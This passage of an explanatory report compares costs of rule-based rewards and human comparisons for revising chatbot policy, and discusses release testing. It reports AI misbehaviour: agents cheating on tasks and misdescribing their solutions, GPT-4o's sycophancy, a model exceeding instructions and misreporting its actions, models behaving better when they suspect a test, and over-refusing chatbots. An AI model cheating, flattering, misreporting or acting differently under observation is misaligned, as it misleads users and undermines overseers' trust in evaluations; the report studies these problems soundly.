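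Someone should also read the answers that went from right to wrong, since the verdict doesn't always show why an answer failed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal test of whether AI agents cheat on tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat so rarely that the flagged runs looked like grader errors. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model's descriptions of its solutions gave numbers that didn't match its code.

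### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

The best-documented testing failure of this kind is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had not revised a rule. Its Model Spec already discouraged this behavior, known as sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

OpenAI said the update added the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company usually tested many small training changes independently, combined them and then evaluated the resulting model. It blames the combination of changes in this update for weakening the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. A developer that makes several rule edits at once runs the same risk. An edit that asks for fuller explanations and another that asks for less lecturing might each pass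 when tested alone, but a model trained with both might stop telling users which part of a request it won't help with.

The combined model then went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests on fixed datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought its behavior felt slightly off |
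| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Didn't stop the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test had much the same weakness as a test scored by the training grader, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to the reward. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model agree more, and this then appears in the test as an improvement. Adding more users would have reduced the random error in the result but not this bias.

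The experts' doubts were the only warning, and they were mostly about tone and style. None of the experts explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their research hadn't yet produced a release test. The company chose favorable numbers over the experts' vague impression, which it later called "the wrong call".

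The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer releasing a revised rule should likewise keep the previous model and its matching filter policy ready.

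OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and system prompts, more user testing before release, and further evaluations based on the Model Spec. In the longer account, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also said that expert impressions could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

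OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it gives no scores for the individual changes, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But it is good evidence that a model can pass a broad set of tests and still fail in a way the written specification already describes.

### Testing against the specification

One way to find such gaps is to write test cases for each part of the specification. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, the 596 short conversations that Guo and Wolfe used, take this approach. When the specification changes, evaluators have to update the affected conversations and grading instructions and rescore older models. Otherwise, a chart of compliance over time mixes changes in the models with changes in the rules.

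A test for every sentence in a specification still leaves much of the model's behavior untested. The specification might have one sentence about flattery, but a model can flatter someone about a poem, a business plan or a decision to stop taking medication. The developer needs to test each sentence of a revised rule in several situations, including some where two rules apply at once.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company now combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits designed to provoke bad behavior. For the lock revision, fixed tests would cover the cases the developer has thought of. Monitoring might reveal that users ask about locks in ways the tests didn't include, and an audit might expose the "padlocks of this type" loophole.

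Alignment tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing raised safety concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and misreport what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In early 2025, a test for deception would mostly have been used to track progress, so the decision suggests that such results now carry more weight. The reports don't link the problem to a rule change.

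### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way with users as it does in testing, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Monitoring real use can catch what the tests miss, although this may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

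A model's suspicion that it is in a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

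In an informal test by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 looked better when a sentence told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, cheating in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs instead of 57%. The result comes from one artificial environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern on a larger scale. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a significant effect. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong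 one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

A developer therefore can't correct a test score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The lock revision is especially prone to this problem because a question about picking a padlock looks like a standard test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that guesses it is being tested may refuse, even though it gives users the partial answer they should get. The developer might then conclude that training had failed and train the model further, until it revealed too much in real conversations.

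A developer is less likely to misjudge how a model will behave with users if the test prompts come from real conversations. A limited release lets the developer compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. If a chatbot gives partial answers to 90% of users' questions about padlocks but only 60% of the matching test prompts, the developer should rewrite the test prompts before changing the training.

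## The full cost of a rule edit and of new human comparisons

A retrained chatbot needs the same tests whether the developer edited its criteria or bought new labels. An edit saves nothing on these tests, which limits how far Premise 5 can hold. When OpenAI announced rule-based rewards, it called them faster and more cost-effective but gave no figures in dollars or days. Anyone checking the premise therefore has to build a cost model from whatever prices are public.

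### What each route has to pay for

| Work for one revision | New comparisons | Edited rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the policy | Same for both | Same for both |
| Explain it | Instructions and examples for labelers | Criteria and examples for the grader |
| Collect human judgments | Thousands of ratings or comparisons | A gold set, or changes to an existing one |
| Control quality | Audit the labels, clarify the instructions, relabel | Tune the grader's prompts against the gold set |
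| Prepare the reward | Remove stale pairs, retrain the reward model | Generate synthetic comparisons, refit the weights, run the grader |
| Train, test and release | Same for both | Same for both |

Mu and colleagues did quality control on both the human data and the rules. They say good human data takes weekly audits of a sample of labels to find gaps in the instructions. For example, they had asked labelers for "diverse" responses and later had to explain with examples what they meant. For the rules, they ran each proposition's prompt on the gold set, studied the mistakes and rewrote the prompt, usually several times.

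In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert estimates that a typical contract for several batches of human data costs about $500,000. Buyers throw out much of the first batches because they are still working out what to ask for. Vendors have limited capacity and favor well-known customers with large budgets, so a small developer may have to wait.

Both routes require somebody to write a policy first. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do some of this work by searching the web and drafting sections of an advertising policy from one-sentence descriptions. A second model then used the policy to judge ads. Its average F1 score was 0.68 without the section being tested, 0.75 with the model's draft and 0.85 with the experts' version. The drafts did worst on financial claims (0.60 against 0.83), where the rules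 depend on the company's own compliance language. The lock revision is also a company's own choice, so a model could help with the wording but couldn't look up the decision.

### A revision with assumed prices

Suppose the policy is already decided, and new labels would cost $100,000 and take four weeks, including instructions and audits. A rule edit would cost $5,000 and take two working days. Training and testing would cost $200,000 and take three weeks with either method.

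| | New comparisons | Rule edit | Saved by the edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels or edit | $100,000 | $5,000 | 95% |
| Training and testing | $200,000 | $200,000 | 0% |
| Total cost | $300,000 | $205,000 | 32% |
| Working days | 35 | 17 | 51% |

Editing the rule cuts the cost of the whole revision by about a third, compared with 95% for the first row alone. It saves a larger share of the time than of the money because labeling takes more than half the schedule but accounts for only a third of the cost.

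Over $k$ revisions, the totals are

$$C_{\text{comparisons}} = F_c + k(L+S) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{rules}} = F_r + k(E+S)$$

where $F_c$ and $F_r$ are the costs of setting up each route, $L$ is the cost of labels for one revision, $E$ is the cost of one edit, and $S$ is the shared cost of training and testing. Leaving out the setup costs, the edit saves this share of each revision:

$$\frac{L-E}{L+S}$$

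The setup costs matter to a developer that already buys comparisons but has never used a rule-based reward. It has to write a full set of criteria, label a gold set and build the software that runs the grader. If this costs $150,000 and the comparison route needs no further setup, the totals are:

| Revisions | New comparisons | Rules, including setup | Saved by the rules |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $300,000 | $355,000 | −18% |
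| 2 | $600,000 | $560,000 | 7% |
| 5 | $1,500,000 | $1,175,000 | 22% |
| 10 | $3,000,000 | $2,200,000 | 27% |

The rules lose money on the first revision and recover it on the second. After that, the saving approaches 32% but never reaches it.

### How the saving changes with the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the setup costs.

| Change to the example | New comparisons | Rule edit | Saved by the edit |
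|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deciding the policy adds $50,000 to both | $350,000 | $255,000 | 27% |
| Training and testing cost $1 million | $1,100,000 | $1,005,000 | 9% |
| Training and testing cost $20,000 | $120,000 | $25,000 | 79% |
| Labels cost $500,000 | $700,000 | $205,000 | 71% |
| Labels cost $10,000 | $210,000 | $205,000 | 2% |
| The edit adds a category and costs $40,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
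| Five revisions share one training run | $700,000 | $225,000 | 68% |
| The edit fails and the developer starts again | $300,000 | $410,000 | −37% |

The row with five revisions may be the most realistic for a large company. Mu and colleagues assume that a developer retrains its chatbot periodically anyway. If the training run and its tests would happen with or without the new lock rule, they aren't a cost of the revision, and the edit saves 95%. The edit also gives the developer more time to decide, because it can settle a rule two working days before a fixed training date, whereas new labels would require a decision four weeks ahead.

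A failed edit is expensive because the developer pays for training and testing again. Suppose comparisons always work the first time, while a rule edit fails with probability $p$ and the developer repeats the whole process until it succeeds. The expected cost of the edit is then $(E+S)/(1-p)$, and the two routes cost the same when

$$p = 1 - \frac{E+S}{L+S}$$

In the original example, this is 32%. If more than about one edit in three fails, comparisons are cheaper.

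Human comparisons can fail too. Mu and colleagues' first chatbot trained on human safety data refused everything, and they had to correct the data and train again. If one in five rounds of comparisons fails and the developer has to repeat the whole round, rule edits remain cheaper until their failure rate reaches 45%. Testing the grader on matched responses before training costs relatively little and should prevent some of these failures.

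### How many human labels the rules replaced

The best evidence about the amount of human work comes from the main experiment on rule-based rewards. For the human baseline, labelers rated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, or about 26,800 responses, and also supplied an ideal response to every prompt. For the rules, the researchers labeled 518 responses, about one-fiftieth as many as the labelers rated: 268 for requests that the model should answer, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals.

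The difference in work was probably smaller. A labeler gave each response one rating from 1 to 7, while a researcher decided whether each proposition on a list was true of it. If we count only the propositions that apply to each response type, the gold set required about 7,600 yes-or-no judgments, so the ratio of judgments is closer to 3.5 to 1. But a researcher has to read a response only once to make all those judgments, and the labelers had to produce responses as well as rate them. The researchers' time presumably cost more per hour, though.

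Later edits take much less work. Rewording one proposition and rechecking it on all 518 responses, at a minute each, takes under nine hours. Two policy specialists working for two days at $150 an hour would cost $4,800, roughly the price of the edit in the example.

Mu and colleagues also cut the human safety data down to 518 rated responses, the same number as in the gold set, and trained another chatbot on it. The chatbots in this comparison were the smaller ones from their tests with outdated data. The table's two middle columns again follow the paper's text, because the paper's headings for them seem to be swapped.

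| Safety training | No unsafe content | Allowed requests not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 518 human-rated responses | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% | 81.5 |
| All human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
| Rules, with 518 gold labels | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |

With the smaller dataset, the chatbot refused 28.5% of allowed requests and barely learned the ideal refusal style. Its F1 score was lower than the 89.9 of a chatbot trained with no safety data. With four responses per prompt, 518 ratings cover only about 130 prompts, and Mu and colleagues suspect that these were too few for the reward model to learn which requests to refuse.

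The paper calls the comparison a ballpark estimate, since different people labeled the two sets. The rule-based chatbot also got a lot of help from the synthetic responses and the grader, which the other chatbot lacked. The 518 gold labels served only to tune and check that grader. The result therefore shows that a few hundred labels are more useful for checking a capable grader than for training a reward model from scratch, but not how many new comparisons a developer would need to update a reward model that already handles most requests correctly.

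### What human and AI labels cost

Public prices for human labels vary by a factor of about 100. *Notes on RLHF*, a reader's notes on Lambert's textbook, puts human preference data at $1 to $10 or more per prompt. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume $100 for each item an expert labels.

A third estimate can start from working time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed three annotators as they ranked four responses to each of 21 prompts about images. The median was 336 seconds per prompt, but the mean was 684 seconds because a few difficult prompts took very long. The total time depends on the mean, and at that rate 6,700 prompts would take about 1,270 hours.

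| Basis for the estimate | Price | Cost of 6,700 prompts | Saved by a $5,000 edit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Notes on RLHF*, low end | $1 per prompt | $6,700 | 1% |
| *Notes on RLHF*, $10 figure | $10 per prompt | $67,000 | 23% |
| Yang and colleagues' timing | An assumed $50 an hour | $64,000 | 22% |
| Zhu and Kang | $100 per item | $670,000 | 76% |

The last column again adds $200,000 for training and testing. Depending on the price of labels alone, the edit can therefore save almost nothing or three-quarters of the total. Requests that need expert judgment, such as questions about chemistry or medicine, belong near the bottom of the table. A company building a trainer for dementia caregivers told Fortune (2024) that its labeling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and other specialists.

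Yang and colleagues also found that, for 10 of the 21 prompts, none of the four responses was good enough to use as a demonstration. A price per comparison doesn't account for this problem. The lock revision would have it on nearly every prompt if the old chatbot produced only refusals. The team's tool lets an annotator correct the first wrong word in a response and then has the model continue from there. This took 516 seconds on average, about a quarter less than ranking, and always ended with an acceptable response. If a similar tool cut the cost of labels in the original example from $100,000 to $75,000, the rule edit would save 25% instead of 32%.

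AI labels are far cheaper than human ones, although the available prices are rough. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, another set of notes on the textbook, puts the price of an AI label at less than a cent and of a human preference at $1 to $10. A personal blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, uses a lower human price of $0.30 to $0.67 per pair and estimates that AI labels cost about one-eleventh as much. At a cent each, relabeling 100,000 pairs would cost $1,000, plus the cost of any mistakes the judge makes.

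For small training runs, labels can cost far more than computing. Zhu and Kang estimate that training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples worth about $60,000. For the much larger MiniMax-M1, they estimate about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples worth $14 million. They assumed a price of $100 per example for both models, and MiniMax may have obtained some of its data more cheaply from other models. Even at $10 per example, the labels would cost more than the computing in both cases.

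These ratios favor rules, but they leave out testing. If a small project spent $60,000 on labels, $360 on computing and $20,000 on testing, replacing the labels with a $5,000 rule edit would save 68% of the total.

### Cheaper models and the cost of running a grader

The grader's running cost depends heavily on the training recipe. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, each response requires 13 to 18 verdicts, so scoring one response to each of the 5,871 training prompts would take about 84,000 grader calls. At an assumed $0.002 per call, this costs about $170. A newer recipe might sample eight responses to each prompt and go through all the prompts ten times, which would take 6.7 million calls and cost about $13,400. That is more than twice the price of the whole edit in the example.

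This cost is likely to fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a difficult science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At the average rate, the $13,400 grading bill would fall to about $1,000 after a year. The decline is 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the cost of grading chatbot responses may change at a different rate.

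A developer's bills may not fall if it always uses the newest grader. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running the most advanced models has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. To benefit from falling prices, a developer has to decide what accuracy is good enough and look for cheaper models that reach it. It then has to check against the gold set again each time it switches models.

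In the original example, cheaper grading would barely increase the saving, which would rise only from 32% to 33% even if the $5,000 edit were free. Cheaper models would have a larger effect if they also cut the shared costs, for instance by writing test prompts and sorting through changed answers. If the cost of training and testing fell from $200,000 to $100,000, the edit would save 48% of the total.

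### OpenAI's "months to hours" claim

In August 2023, the year before Mu and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI claimed that using GPT-4 for content moderation cut the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours". The slower process involved developing a policy, labeling content and gathering feedback from people. With GPT-4, experts clarify the policy's wording wherever the model's labels differ from their own.

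OpenAI didn't report how long any policy change took under either system. Its description of the new process begins "once a policy guideline is written", which leaves out the time people spend deciding what to allow. OpenAI also mentioned later steps, which were turning the finished policy into classifiers, training a smaller model for large volumes, and having people monitor the results, but it gave no time or cost for any of them.

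Experts rely on GPT-4's explanations of its labels to find ambiguous wording. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* questioned whether those explanations would be accurate. If GPT-4 gives a plausible but false reason for a label, the experts may rewrite a sentence that wasn't causing the problem and need another round.

OpenAI was right that human moderators are one source of delay. They interpret a new policy differently, and some take longer than others to absorb it, so labels are inconsistent for a while after every change. A model can apply the new text immediately, and filters that read the policy have since made this practical.

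The claim applies much less to a chatbot that has to learn the new rule. In the worked example, cutting the edit from two days to two hours would shorten the whole revision only from 17 working days to just over 15, because training and testing would still take 15 days.

### When new comparisons are worth their price

A developer that already has labelers, instructions and a reward model may do better to buy new comparisons for a narrow revision. At $10 each, 1,000 comparisons about locks cost $10,000, only $5,000 more than a rule edit. Saving $5,000 per revision, the developer would need 30 such revisions to recover $150,000 spent on setting up a rule-based reward. Buying comparisons would also avoid the need to choose weights between an old reward model and a new rule.

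New human comparisons are also worth collecting when people's preferences are hard to put into words or when AI judges don't share them. Lambert reports that in academic work, AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones. But this depends on whose preferences the labels are meant to represent. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, relabeled existing datasets. On one dataset, the largest model matched the original labels 90% of the time. On Anthropic's older human comparisons, none of the five did better than about 51%, which is roughly chance. People agree with one another on only about 63% of those comparisons, so even a perfect judge could not score very high.

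The two researchers also examined preferences from people in different countries and age groups. Before alignment training, a model's internal activity differed between the responses these people preferred and those they rejected, but most of that difference was gone after standard training. A developer that wants its chatbot to suit a particular community should therefore ask members of that community, at least until it has checked that an AI judge agrees with them.

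The developer may not have to ask people for comparisons often. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity using 500 labeled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. Chatbots trained on the larger set did better than chatbots trained directly on the 500 pairs. At $10 a pair, 500 labels cost $5,000, the same as the rule edit in the example. Nobody has tried this after a policy revision, and the developer would still need unlabeled pairs that contain the kind of answer it now wants.

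Human comparisons can also be worth their higher price if they prevent harmful mistakes. On unsafe requests from real users, Mu and colleagues' rule-based chatbot gave three to four more unsafe answers per 100 than the one trained on human safety data. If a service received 100,000 such requests before the next revision, it would give 3,000 to 4,000 more unsafe answers. The $95,000 saved by the edit would equal about $24 to $32 per additional unsafe answer. A developer that values the average harm from these answers at more than that should pay for the comparisons, unless it can improve the rules. It would also have to put a dollar value on needless refusals, which were 12 percentage points more common with the human data.

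Some companies now buy human comparisons mainly to test models. Lambert notes that Arena, which runs a public ranking of chatbots based on people's votes, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of selling such tests to businesses. A developer that edits its rules can also buy a small test. In the original example, it could spend $15,000 of its savings on 1,500 comparisons of the old and new chatbots' answers, mostly to questions near the new boundary. The revision would then cost $220,000, which is 27% less than retraining on new labels, and people would have checked the answers independently of the grader.
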